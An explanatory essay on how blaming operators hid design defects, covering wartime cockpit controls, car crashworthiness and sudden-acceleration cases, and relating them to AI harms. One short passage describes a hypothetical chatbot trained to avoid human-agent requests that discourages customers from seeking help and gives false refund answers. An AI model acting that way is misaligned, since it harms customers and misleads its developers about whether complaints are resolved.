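# Blaming operators for design defects: the historical record and what it implies for harms from AI

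## What is operator blame, and how can it hide a design defect?

Operator blame means attributing an accident to the operator, the person who was using or supervising the machine when the harm occurred, such as a driver, a pilot, a nurse or a chatbot user. The attribution is often correct. But makers and authorities have sometimes blamed the operators of cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices for years before acknowledging that the machine's design had helped cause the accidents. Some harms from AI systems now raise the same question of whether design contributed, because they are easy to blame on the user.

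### Wheels and flaps

One of the earliest cases to be studied systematically is a mistake that American military pilots made during the Second World War. An aircraft lands with its wheels and its flaps, the hinged surfaces at the back of the wing, lowered. Once it is on the runway, the pilot or copilot raises the flaps. In several types of aircraft, crews kept raising the wheels instead, and the aircraft dropped onto its belly.

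In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field, the Army Air Forces' engineering centre in Ohio, got the job of finding out why crews were raising the wheels instead of the flaps (Roscoe, 1997, *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*). Chapanis noticed that in the P-47 fighter and the B-17 and B-25 bombers, the wheel and flap controls sat side by side, and in most cases they were identical toggle switches or nearly identical levers. In the C-47 transport the two controls were apart and worked in different ways, and copilots did not make the mistake. If carelessness or poor training had been the whole explanation, C-47 crews should have made it too.

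Chapanis's remedy was to make the controls distinguishable by touch. Mechanics fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the landing-gear control and a wedge to the end of the flap control. Crews of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels after landing, according to Roscoe, and after the war the shaped controls became a worldwide standard.

This story calls for some caution, because Roscoe was writing largely from memory and correspondence, half a century later, and gives no count of mishaps before and after the change. Popular versions tend to centre on the B-17, which may be a mistake. In *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, a 2018 thread on an amateur aviation forum, a contributor working from Boeing's microfilmed drawings reported that every B-17 from the E model onward had a spring-loaded guard over the landing-gear switch. Another contributor, who flies in a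 surviving B-17G, posted a photograph of its switches, which have guards but no wheel or wedge on them. A forum is weak evidence, but the details are specific, and they suggest that the shaped knobs reached fewer wartime aircraft than the story implies.

Better evidence that the remedy works comes from an experiment by Joseph Weitz at the Army Air Forces' School of Aviation Medicine. Fitts (1947) included it in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, a volume of wartime and post-war studies. Weitz's subjects watched pairs of red and green lights and pulled whichever of four handles matched the pattern. After eight trials Weitz moved the correct handles, much as a pilot finds them moved on changing to another type of aircraft. When each handle kept its own shape and colour, people did about as well as a comparison group whose handles had stayed put. When the handles were all alike, errors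 jumped on the first trial after the move, and the group made more errors than its own comparison group on each of the next seven trials. These subjects could see the handles and sat at a mock-up with nothing at stake, so the result doesn't establish how large the effect would be in a cockpit at night. It does show that the same change of layout can produce many errors or few, depending on whether the handles have distinct shapes and colours.

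### What the pilots reported

Paul Fitts, who ran the psychology branch that opened at Wright Field in 1945, and Captain Richard Jones later asked pilots directly about their mistakes. Their 1947 study of controls covered 460 errors. According to the study, as quoted in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022), the services at the time expected engineers to prevent accidents caused by equipment failure and left accidents caused by pilot error to whoever ran selection, training and operations.

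This division explains much of how blame can hide a defect. When an investigator writes "pilot error" on a report, it goes to the people who choose and train pilots. They respond with better selection and more training, which may help a little. The engineers never see the report, so the next aircraft is built with the same two switches. The habit of blaming operators is older than aviation psychology. Starr (2015), in Nautilus' *The Tricks Used by Pilots, Surgeons & Engineers to Overcome Human Error*, recounts that industrial psychologists of the early twentieth century studied "accident-prone" workers. One of them, Eric Farmer, devised tests to screen out such workers or place them where they could do the least harm.

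According to an undated newspaper article about what appears to be the same study, half of the control errors involved operating the wrong control, and confusing the flap and wheel controls alone accounted for one in eight. The article quotes Robert Garrett of the Civil Aeronautics Board, and an R. V. Garrett at the Board was on the distribution list for the Wright Field reports. Although the article describes look-alike controls and calls for standard cockpits, its headline was *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*.

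A companion report by Fitts and Jones (1947), *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, covered 270 errors in reading instruments. The researchers interviewed fifty pilots individually and fifty more in groups, and collected further accounts on printed forms, all of them anonymous. They accepted only detailed accounts from the pilot who had made the error or from an eyewitness. Pilots most often misread the altimeter, which showed height with three pointers on one dial. Thirty-six pilots described misreading it by exactly 1,000 feet, and most of those who misread it believed they were higher than they were. One recalled taking over from a copilot who had kept descending towards the ground on a dark night: "This incident might seem extremely stupid, but it was not the first time". The person who erred was flying as first pilot in 125 of the 270 cases, while 48 cases involved cadets, so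 these were not mainly beginners' mistakes.

The two studies have limits. Fitts and Jones started from the openly stated assumption that many so-called pilot errors were really due to design. They collected errors but had no count of how often pilots read the same dial correctly. Their work therefore shows that experienced pilots made these mistakes and that the mistakes clustered around particular instruments and controls, but not what share of crashes a better cockpit would have prevented. At about the same time, Lieutenant General Ira Eaker, deputy commander of the Army Air Forces, was telling a Senate subcommittee that pilot error accounted for roughly 70 per cent of military air accidents, according to a photograph caption at the Truman Library. Fitts and Jones had no need to dispute that figure, because it measured how often a pilot did the wrong thing and not why.

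Such errors also occurred outside aircraft. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted their questions to ask people about driving cars and using computers, and found that the control errors in the two settings were very similar. The categories of instrument-reading error applied less well.

### Error, misuse and defect

An *operator error* is an action or omission, made in good faith, that somebody then names as the cause of a harm. An example is a copilot pulling up the wheels while meaning to pull up the flaps. Designers and regulators of medical devices prefer the term *use error*, meaning a use that leads to an unintended result, because it leaves open whether the user was at fault.

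The cognitive scientist Donald Norman would go further and drop the term "human error". His example is Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft bound for Mars. In 1988 a ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. The omission set off a test routine meant only for use on the ground, and the craft began to tumble and never recovered. The controller took no further part in operating Phobos. Norman argues that if radio noise had corrupted the same command, nobody would have blamed the controllers. Engineers would have asked why the designers had left out the error-detecting codes that are standard practice against noise, and human slips are at least as predictable as noise. This is a good argument for examining the design every time, but a less persuasive one for abolishing the term, since people do sometimes err in ways that no affordable design would catch, and accident records need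 a way to describe those cases.

*Misuse* is use that the maker forbids or did not intend, whether careless or malicious. It differs from error in what the operator is trying to do. A copilot who grabs the wrong switch has made an error, because he was trying to operate the aircraft as its maker intended. If he tapes back the guard on the landing-gear switch to save a second on each flight, he is deliberately going against the manual, which is misuse. It is probably also *foreseeable misuse*, because anyone who has watched a busy crew can guess that some of them will tape back an awkward guard. A maker could reasonably expect such misuse and may therefore have to design against it.

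A *design defect* is a hazard in a product's design, so every unit has it. For example, if the design of an aircraft places two look-alike switches side by side, every aircraft of that type has the same hazard. A cracked switch in a single aircraft is a fault in that unit, and replacing the switch fixes it.

All of these terms can apply to the same accident, as one at Shannon Airport in Ireland shows. TIME's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* reported that a Pan American Constellation had landed normally and was taxiing in when the pilot called for flaps up. The copilot had flown many hours in another airliner, the DC-4, and reached for the lever where a DC-4 has its flap control. On the Constellation, that lever worked the landing gear. A safety lock meant to keep the wheels from retracting on the ground failed. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was beyond repair.

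The accident would not have happened if the copilot had looked before pulling, if the two manufacturers had put the lever in the same place, so that his habit raised the flaps, or if the lock had worked and kept the wheels down despite his mistake. (A lock of this sort is an *interlock*, a device that physically prevents a dangerous action or machine state. Missing interlocks were also a factor in the overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s.) The copilot made a mistake, and the layout made that mistake likely. It is unclear from TIME's report whether the lock had a design defect or was merely broken on that one aircraft. The hazard came from the difference between the two cockpits, so it is also awkward to call the Constellation's lever defective on its own, since a pilot who had never flown a DC-4 might have had no trouble with it.

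Roscoe overstates the case when he writes that the wartime pilot errors "were really cockpit design errors", because this replaces one single cause with another. The Association for Psychological Science puts it better in a short account of Chapanis's career, which says that the confusion of the switches "contributed to" the crashes. Fitts and Jones also considered both the pilots and the equipment, and sent their instrument report to the offices responsible for pilot selection and training as well as to the equipment laboratories. The reason for starting with the equipment was practical, since Fitts observed that minor design changes frequently improved performance more than months of intensive training did.

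Operator blame hides a design defect when the search for causes stops at the operator. This can happen even when the accident report is entirely true. Some person nearly always touched the machine last, which is one reason automated systems can produce what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

### Three responses to a harm

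Arguments about blame often fail to distinguish three responses that need different evidence. One is to blame an operator who acted in good faith, as happened in the wartime "pilot error" reports. Everyone agreed that the pilot had crashed by mistake, and the open question was what had caused the mistake. Investigators can answer that by comparing designs or by checking whether the error rate falls after a redesign.

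Deliberate misuse is different from error because the operator intends the forbidden act. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot, deliberately flew a Germanwings airliner into the French Alps. Relabelling a switch would not have stopped him, but Starr points out that investigators still had questions about the system, including how Lubitz had been able to lock the captain out of the cockpit. The operator is guilty in such cases whether or not the design was also at fault, and an argument that it was has to consider what the maker could have foreseen and what a safeguard would have cost.

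A maker may also deny that its product did any harm, as cigarette companies long did about lung cancer. The operator's conduct is then irrelevant, and evidence that the product causes the injury settles the dispute.

The history of authorities wrongly blaming well-meaning pilots gives us some reason to doubt the next report that blames a well-meaning operator, but very little reason to doubt a maker who says that a criminal used its product to commit a crime.

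### How long recognition takes

The *delay in recognition* of a defect is the time from the first known harm until the maker or an authority acknowledges the defect. This delay can be hard to calculate, as the case of the cockpit controls shows.

The delay between the first harm and recognition of the design defect was a year or two, or about a quarter of a century, depending on which dates one chooses. It could start with the first wheels-up accident that came from confusing the two controls, or when somebody noticed a pattern. No one seems to have recorded that first accident, and at the time it would have been filed as a pilot's mistake, with no connection made to the design. If the forum's reading of the Boeing drawings is right, someone at the company had thought about accidental retraction before Chapanis investigated it. The end date is just as uncertain. Chapanis's fix dates from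 1943, but a workshop modification is hardly a public admission. The Fitts and Jones reports came out in 1947, but from a military laboratory with no power over civil aircraft. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Design-Induced Pilot Error* (1967) officially recognized the problem in its title.

In a lawsuit, the choice of dates can affect how much the company pays. An injured person's lawyers will want to measure the delay from the first complaint the company received, while the company will prefer the date its engineers confirmed the fault. The end date can also be disputed, because a company may recall or quietly redesign a product while denying any defect. Any figure for a delay therefore needs to state both dates. Delays are also hard to compare across industries because only defects that somebody eventually recognised have an end date, so the average leaves out those still recorded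 as operator error.

### Machines with objectives

A landing-gear switch does the same thing whoever throws it, and an inspector can quickly find out what that is. A defect in an AI system can be harder to find. Suppose a shop wants a chatbot that resolves customers' complaints, and its developers train it by rewarding conversations that end without a request for a human agent. Training may then produce a chatbot that discourages customers from asking for one, whether or not their complaints have been resolved. A *system objective* is what a system's behaviour actually works toward, which in this case is avoiding requests for human help. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between that objective and what the developers or users intended. A customer who gives up, or who acts on a confident but false answer about refunds, can look like someone who failed to ask the right question. The hazard here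 comes from what the training rewarded, which neither the customer nor an inspector reading the conversation afterwards would necessarily see.

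## Why were drivers blamed for road deaths until the 1960s?

In the wartime cockpits, the layout of the controls helped cause the pilot's mistake. A car's design can kill a driver even when it played no part in his mistake. If he hits a tree because he was looking out of the side window, he may have only himself to blame for the crash, but whether he survives depends largely on what the inside of the car does to his head and chest. For about forty years, American road-safety policy paid little attention to how cars injured people in crashes, because it aimed to prevent crashes, chiefly by getting people to drive better.

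### The nut behind the wheel

According to *A Moment in Time*, Weingroff's history of one federal campaign, people in the field in the 1950s compared road safety to a three-legged stool whose legs were the road, the car and the driver. Highway agencies worked on the road, and the federal government had no authority to make carmakers build safer cars. Most public programmes therefore tried to change the behaviour of the driver, "the nut behind the wheel", through stricter licensing, high-school driving courses and publicity.

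The most ambitious piece of publicity was Safe Driving Day, for which President Eisenhower asked the country to get through 15 December 1954 without a traffic accident. Fifty-one people died on the roads that day, against 60 on the comparable Wednesday a year earlier. Chance could easily explain nine fewer deaths, but the fall in injuries, from 1,807 to 966, is harder to explain that way. The organisers tried again on 1 December 1955, when 89 people died, eight more than on the comparable day in 1954, and there was no third attempt.

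Carmakers helped shape this focus on drivers. Harlow Curtice, the president of General Motors, chaired the presidential committee that promoted Safe Driving Day. The lawyer Ralph Nader, who attacked this arrangement in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, wrote that two bodies backed by the car and insurance industries funded most of the committee's senior staff salaries. The Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), a history that summarises the book at length, repeats a complaint that William Bethea, the committee's director until 1961, made to Nader that its members "never want to talk about the vehicle". The safety programme's slogan was the "three Es" of engineering, education and enforcement. Nader pointed out that education and enforcement were directed at motorists, and that engineering referred to highways rather than cars.

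Nader was hostile to the car industry, and the industry's influence can't be the whole explanation. John Connor, a former General Motors director who became Secretary of Commerce, called it a fallacy that driver error caused almost all accidents. He traced the belief to accident reports that focused on traffic violations, to the legal concept of liability, and to safe-driving campaigns. An officer looking for a violation will usually find one, and has no reason to record a sharp edge on the dashboard. Connor also cited a government analysis that contradicted the old idea of the accident-prone driver. Almost entirely different people had accidents each year, so removing everyone who had two or more in one year would have made virtually no difference to the next year's total. The belief persists in the often-repeated claim that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes.

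The people running the driver-centred approach could point to a falling death rate. Time reported in the mid-1950s that deaths per 100 million miles had dropped from 16 in 1930 to 6.5, and quoted a National Safety Council expert who ranked the car as the safest of three elements in road safety and the driver as the least safe. Nader replied that the rate per mile made the record look better than it was, because people were driving more. Deaths per 100,000 inhabitants had fallen only slightly, from 26.1 in 1940 to 24.9 in 1964. Neither measure separates the effect of better driving from that of better roads, cars or hospitals.

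In *Four Paradigms*, Norton (2015) warns historians against judging one era of traffic safety by the standards of another. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, a short guide that draws on Norton's work, lists poorly designed roads, reckless drivers and jaywalkers among the accepted culprits of the period. So safety officials accepted that bad design could kill people, but they applied the idea mainly to roads.

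### The second collision

A crash usually involves two collisions. First, the car hits something and its front crumples as it stops. An occupant without a seat belt keeps moving at the original speed until he hits the steering wheel, dashboard or windscreen, which is the *second collision*. *Crashworthiness* is how well a car protects its occupants in a crash.

The force on a car's occupant in a crash depends heavily on the distance over which he stops. If he slows at a steady rate from speed *v* over a distance *d*, the force on a body of mass *m* is *mv*²/2*d*. If a rigid steering hub stops a 75-kilogram driver moving at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) in 5 centimetres, the force is about 145,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15-tonne lorry, and he decelerates at nearly 200 times the acceleration of gravity. If a belt and a crumpling front end let him stop over half a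 metre, both figures fall to a tenth, though he was going just as fast and may have made the same mistake. Real decelerations are less steady than this, and the injury also depends on what he hits, since a narrow knob does more damage than a padded panel.

Hugh De Haven, an American inventor, reached this conclusion by studying people who had survived when they might have been expected to die. He first dropped eggs onto foam from ten feet up, then turned to newspaper reports of falls. His 1942 paper in *War Medicine* analysed eight people who had survived falls from heights of 50 to 150 feet. Another man he studied fell from a 175-foot smokestack onto loose rubble and spent only a day in hospital. De Haven later recalled working out that a head could be injured by hitting something solid at 15 miles per hour, but that hitting a surface at 50 caused less force than slipping on ice if the surface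 gave way by five or six inches. Because he selected survivors, his cases can't be used to estimate the odds of surviving a fall. They show that a human body can withstand a very sudden stop if whatever it hits gives way, which suggests that deaths in moderate car crashes were avoidable.

De Haven's research led to a crash-injury project at Cornell University's medical college, which at first studied aircraft crashes. In the 1950s the researchers turned to cars and collected reports from police and doctors. They found that doors often burst open on impact, and that people thrown out were much more likely to die than people who stayed inside. Part of that difference probably arose because more violent crashes are more likely to throw people out. Still, stronger latches were a cheap remedy, and carmakers began fitting them in the mid-1950s, before any federal standard required them.

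William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the federal road-safety agency in 1966, later created a grid of opportunities to prevent or reduce harm from crashes. The Haddon matrix divides a crash into three phases and lists factors involving the person, the vehicle and the surroundings in each phase. The entries below are examples.

| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
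| Before the crash | The driver is drunk | The brakes are worn | A hedge hides the junction |
| During the crash | A passenger wears no belt | The steering column is rigid | A tree stands close to the road |
| After the crash | The victim is frail | The fuel tank leaks | The hospital is an hour away |

A campaign for careful driving works mainly on the top left-hand cell of the matrix. Laying out all the cells makes it harder to stop after filling in the first, though the matrix doesn't show which cell offers the most safety for the money.

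### How Congress came to regulate the car

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, took the argument to general readers in April 1959 with a magazine article, "Epidemic on the Highways". He treated road injuries as a public-health problem and put much of the blame on the car industry. Nader published "The Safe Car You Can't Buy" the same month. Moynihan joined the Labor Department under President Kennedy, and in 1964 he hired Nader as a part-time consultant. The report Nader wrote there attracted almost no notice.

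The industry thought safer cars were a distraction. John Gordon, president of General Motors, told the National Safety Congress in 1961 that giving up on teaching drivers and instead designing cars to make collisions harmless was "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking". Nobody had proposed that the country stop teaching drivers. When Nader testified to a Senate subcommittee in February 1966, he granted that people would make mistakes, look out of the window and drive drunk. He wanted cars to provide a "second line of defense" for them and for anyone they hit, and argued that building such cars was cheaper and quicker than getting every driver to behave perfectly.

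By then *Unsafe at Any Speed* had been out for about ten weeks. General Motors made Nader's case more famous by having private detectives investigate him, and its president, James Roche, apologised for this at a Senate hearing that March. Later that year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set minimum safety standards for new cars in general. In 1965 the government had already issued standards for the cars it bought itself, which called for an impact-absorbing steering assembly in 1967 models. General Motors introduced an energy-absorbing steering column across its 1967 passenger cars (Lundstrom and Cichowski, 1969, *Field experience with the energy absorbing steering column*).

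### What a carmaker owes a driver who crashes

Meanwhile, courts disagreed about whether a carmaker owed any duty to people in crashes that its car hadn't caused. Roy Evans died when another car struck the left side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon. The plaintiff argued that the wagon's X-shaped frame, which had no side rails, let the side collapse on him. In the Seventh Circuit's *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), two of the three appeal judges held that there was no case to try. They reasoned that collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose, even if General Motors could foresee them. The company could also foresee that people would drive into lakes, they said, and nobody expected it to fit pontoons. They thought the legislature should decide whether cars had to be safe to crash in.

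The pontoon comparison fails because cars crash far more often than they end up in water. Another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, rejected the reasoning behind it two years later in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft back into his head. According to his complaint, the shaft was a single solid piece that ran from just ahead of the front tyres to directly in front of the driver. General Motors answered that it had no duty to make a car safer to occupy in a collision. The court called this view of a car's "intended use" unrealistic. It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills somebody, so the road use that cars are sold for includes crashes.

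The judges held that a maker had to take reasonable care to reduce injuries in a collision, though it didn't have to build a car that was accident-proof or could float. It was liable only for injuries beyond those the crash would have caused with a sound design. A careless driver could therefore be responsible for a crash while the maker was responsible for part of the injury. General Motors also argued that safety standards should come from the new federal act. The judges replied that the act expressly left ordinary liability in place, even for a maker that met every federal standard. They sent the case back without deciding whether the Corvair's steering was defective, having assumed for the sake of argument that it was.

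The split caused confusion for some years. Haase's *Automobile Crashworthiness* mentions a federal judge who predicted that Maryland would follow *Larsen*, which a Maryland appeals court then rejected. But most courts came to accept *Larsen*. In *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), about a lorry driver who died of burns after his fuel tank ruptured, the Seventh Circuit abandoned the rule it had set in *Evans*.

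### The Corvair on the test track

In his opening chapter, Nader had made a different charge against the Corvair, a rear-engined car. He wrote that the rear end tended to break away in a turn, causing the driver to lose control or the car to roll over. In September 1970 he wrote to the Secretary of Transportation that General Motors had hidden tests proving this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed the company's documents, then tested a 1963 Corvair against a Falcon, a Valiant, a Volkswagen, a Renault and a later Corvair.

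Most cars of the time understeered, meaning that they drifted towards the outside of a hard turn and the driver had to steer more. The Corvair switched to oversteering, or turning more sharply than the driver intended, at a sideways acceleration between 0.4 and 0.5 times gravity. General Motors research suggested that drivers dodging an unexpected obstacle seldom exceed about 0.3 times gravity. In some tests the Volkswagen and the Renault tipped onto the outriggers that kept them from overturning, but the 1963 Corvair never did. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) concluded that the car was no more likely than its contemporaries to go out of control or roll over.

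That largely clears the Corvair's handling, with some reservations. The agency acknowledged that nobody had validated its tests or matched them to real driving manoeuvres. Of two accident studies, one found a higher share of rollovers for the Corvair than for other cars, and the other found a slightly lower share. Critics also worried partly that a driver used to understeering cars might instinctively do the wrong thing in a Corvair, much as the copilot at Shannon reached for the lever where a DC-4 has its flaps. A machine did the steering in the agency's tests, which made them repeatable but left out the driver's habits. The tests also had no bearing on the steering shaft that hit Larsen. The Corvair's handling was Nader's most famous example and probably his weakest, but his argument about the second collision did not depend on it.

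### Did safer cars save lives?

The largest estimate of lives saved by the new equipment comes from Kahane (2015), *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, a report for NHTSA. It estimates that the equipment saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, including more than 330,000 saved by seat belts, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Kahane's statistical model starts with recorded deaths and adds the people who would have died without the equipment. For example, if a device cuts an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 20 per cent and 80 people die in cars that have it, about 100 would have died without it, so it saved about 20. The model repeats this calculation for each technology, using NHTSA's earlier studies of how well each one works.

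This method takes the crashes as given, so it can't detect whether safer cars led people to drive worse. The economist Sam Peltzman had argued in 1975 that they did. He reasoned that drivers trade safety against speed and convenience, so a better-protected driver will accept more risk. He projected death rates from the years before regulation and found that total deaths afterwards were about as high as projected. His figures over time suggested that regulation had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

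Leon Robertson, a safety researcher, objected that Peltzman's totals combined the regulated cars with vehicles the standards didn't cover, such as motorcycles. Robert Crandall and John Graham re-examined the question in 1984 and found some sign of riskier driving, but too little to offset the lives saved. Peltzman's mechanism also requires drivers to notice the protection. That is plausible for better brakes, which drivers feel every day, but much less so for a collapsible steering column, which most drivers never think about. Even so, Heitmann notes in *Automobile Safety* that critics in the early twenty-first century still held that safety features had done little and that deaths ultimately depended on drivers' judgement.

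Seat belts complicate both sides' arguments. Nader told the Senate that measures work better when they don't depend on people's repeated cooperation, yet more than half of Kahane's total comes from seat belts, which protect only the people who fasten them. Most American drivers didn't wear them until states began requiring it in 1984, so the largest saving from better equipment also needed education and enforcement.

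## Who was at fault when drivers reported sudden unintended acceleration?

By the late 1980s thousands of American drivers had reported that their cars shot forwards or backwards while they were pressing the brake. Carmakers answered that the drivers had been pressing the accelerator, and the evidence supports that explanation for most of these accidents. Unlike the wartime pilots, whose mistakes nobody disputed, these drivers denied making any, so investigators first had to work out what had happened. They found that the pedals in some cars made pressing the wrong one more likely, and that a simple interlock prevented many of the accidents.

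### The Audi 5000

Drivers complained about almost every make of automatic car, but the Audi 5000, a German luxury saloon, had the worst record. Multinational Monitor (1987), a magazine that Nader had founded, put the toll at 1,500 accidents, more than 400 injuries and seven deaths. Typically the car idled normally in Park, then took off when the driver shifted into Drive or Reverse. One Audi crushed a boy against the back wall of a garage even though, according to the magazine, the driver had hit the brakes. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP99-004* (2000) gives a rate of 586 reports per 100,000 Audi 5000s for model years 1978 to 1987.

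On 23 November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a segment on the car called "Out of Control". According to a catalogue entry by IRE, an organisation of investigative journalists, the segment charged that Audi blamed drivers while discreetly recalling engine parts. It also showed an Audi's accelerator going to the floor by itself. According to NHTSA, a consultant working for plaintiffs had drilled a hole in the car's transmission and used a switch, out of camera range, to inject compressed air, which opened the throttle. The agency never found a production car with a similar arrangement, so the demonstration was not evidence about the cars people had bought. In 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Audi is looking to two new models to halt sales slide* said that Audi had been one of Europe's fastest-growing car exporters but that its long-term prospects were now questionable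 at best.

### What federal investigators found

In October 1987 the head of NHTSA ordered an independent review. Engineers at a Transportation Department research centre, working with a panel of outside experts, studied ten car models and interviewed drivers. Pollard and Sussman (1989) reported the results in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*.

An engine can't produce full power unless the throttle opens to let in more air. In these cars only the driver's foot or the cruise control could push the throttle wide open, although a sticking part could hold it there. The engineers therefore ran Audi cruise controls for months in a test chamber while varying the temperature and voltage and adding radio interference. They also hit test cars with sparks of up to 25,000 volts. None of this opened a throttle significantly. Next they simulated the worst cruise-control fault they could devise,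 let the car accelerate for two seconds and applied the brake with 60 pounds of force. The two Audi 5000s they tested this way each travelled less than 19 feet in total, a little more than the length of the car.

The pattern of complaints also suggested that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. Almost none involved manual cars, whose drivers have to place both feet carefully to move off. The complaint rate fell steeply as cars accumulated miles, which fits drivers getting used to the pedals better than it fits parts wearing out. Most drivers said the brakes had failed, but investigators found physical signs of failure in only a handful of the thousands of cars. Where nothing indicated a stuck throttle or a faulty cruise control, Pollard and Sussman called it "inescapable" that the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both together. A Canadian government study also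 blamed driver error, and a Japanese one found no common mechanical cause.

Some Audi 5000s did have a faulty idle stabiliser, which controls engine speed when the driver's foot is off the accelerator. The fault could make the car lurch forward at up to 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity for less than two seconds. This was far short of full power, but it may have startled some drivers into stamping on the wrong pedal. NHTSA's test centre triggered a sudden fast idle while 32 ordinary drivers took turns in a 1986 Audi. One pressed the accelerator by mistake, and the experimenter had to cut the engine. John Tomerlin ran two larger tests, the first for the magazine *Road & Track*, in which unexpected surges of power led to two such mistakes among 130 drivers and one among 169. Four mistakes are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a minor fault can lead a driver to press the wrong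 pedal.

An experienced driver could press the wrong pedal for as long as 12 seconds without noticing. The psychologist Richard Schmidt, whose 1989 paper NHTSA quotes, explained that practised foot movements are almost automatic and give the driver little effective feedback. A driver who expects the car to slow but feels it accelerate may panic and press harder. Many of the drivers who denied making a mistake were probably sincere.

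### Pedals and shift locks

Driver error alone couldn't explain why some models attracted so many more complaints than others. Pollard and Sussman measured the pedals of seventeen vehicles with a device that pressed the brake and accelerator together, as a badly placed foot might. The cars with high complaint rates mostly had pedals no more than about two and a half inches apart, and they started moving when the device pushed the accelerator about an inch or less further down than the brake. Test drivers said pressing both pedals in these cars felt much like pressing the brake alone. The Honda Civic had similar pedals without a high complaint rate, perhaps because its weaker engine gave drivers time to notice their mistake. The sample is small, but it suggests that pedal layout mattered.

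Pollard and Sussman identified three possible remedies: moving the pedals further apart, raising the brake pedal and fitting a *shift lock*. A shift lock keeps an automatic gearbox in Park until the driver presses the brake. If the driver presses the accelerator by mistake, the engine races but the car stays where it is. The lock also makes drivers practise finding the brake every time they set off.

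Audi complaints peaked when network television covered the problem, so comparing complaints before and after the locks appeared could be misleading. Pollard and Sussman instead compared Audi 5000s with and without a lock over the same period, from September 1986 to November 1988. The complaint rate was about 60 per cent lower for cars with locks. Owners who had a lock fitted may have been less inclined to blame the car, which could account for part of the difference.

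Ford later made shift locks standard, and NHTSA compared complaint rates for three model lines built between 1985 and 1993. The figures below are complaints to the agency per 100,000 vehicles.

| Model | Without shift lock | With shift lock | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ford Thunderbird and Mercury Cougar | 17.3 | 2.9 | 83% |
| Ford Aerostar | 16.6 | 1.7 | 90% |
| Lincoln Town Car | 14.8 | 4.1 | 72% |

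Fading publicity may explain some of these reductions, but probably not all. For the 1990 Thunderbird and Cougar, Ford tried a weaker interlock, which required the driver to press the brake when starting the engine but not when shifting out of Park. Ford's figures show 154 reports per 100,000 cars for the 1989 models, 55 for the 1990 models and 11 for the 1991 models, which had shift locks. The newer cars had spent less time on the road when Ford stopped counting, so the true reduction was probably smaller.

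NHTSA took the success of shift locks, which make drivers press the brake before shifting, as evidence of pedal error, because a lock changes only what the driver does. Their success is strong evidence against the drivers' own account that the cars overpowered them while they were braking, since a lock should not have helped in that case. It is weaker evidence about how the accidents began, because a driver who is pressing the brake can also hold a car that lurches from an idle fault.

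Some people still reject the 1989 finding. In *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, Belt (2025) points again to the drivers' reports of ineffective brakes. Any rival explanation also has to account for the shift-lock figures and the near absence of complaints about manual cars, which are hard to explain unless drivers pressed the wrong pedal.

Shift locks can't help once a car is in gear or if they aren't working. In Minneapolis, a police van accelerated into a parade crowd and killed two people after a city garage had accidentally disabled its shift lock. But shift locks prevented enough accidents to suggest that the carmaker shared responsibility with the driver. *Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy critical of carmakers, counts poor pedal placement and the lack of a shift lock as design defects that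 induce driver error. By that definition, the Audi 5000 had a design defect, though not the one most of its drivers alleged.

### Four explanations for Toyota

The dispute resumed two decades later with complaints about Toyotas. In April 2010 the Congressional Research Service (2010) found no consensus on whether the cause was floor mats, sticking pedals, driver error, electronics or some combination.

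A loose or badly fitting floor mat can hold the accelerator down after the driver lifts his foot. Toyota issued a recall for this in late 2009 and another a few months later because some accelerator pedals could stick by themselves. The two recalls eventually covered nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. With either defect, the driver might have done nothing wrong. According to HuffPost, NHTSA added a third cause in February 2011, drivers pressing the wrong pedal, while outside experts suspected a fourth, faulty electronics.

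Electronic faults needed a new investigation because Toyota had changed how the throttle worked. In 1980s cars, a foot or the cruise control had to move the throttle. From the 2002 Camry onwards, Toyota replaced the mechanical linkage with pedal sensors, a computer and a motor, so software was involved every time the throttle opened. The old argument that almost nothing except a foot could produce full power no longer applied. Yet the National Academies reported that NHTSA was still sorting complaints with criteria derived from the 1989 study.

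### What NASA tested and could not exclude

At NHTSA's request, NASA engineers spent much of 2010 looking for an electronic fault. They had access to Toyota's circuit designs and source code, and to six cars bought from owners who had complained.

NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) describes how engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for paths that could open the throttle, simulated electrical faults, and exposed the six cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels. The interference slowed or stalled some engines but never made one accelerate.

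Among 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration that NHTSA received about all makes between 2000 and 2010, 3,054 concerned Toyotas. Complaints rose with publicity, but they did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. Some models had slightly more complaints and others slightly fewer. This is evidence against electronics as the main cause, though it can't rule out a rare electronic fault.

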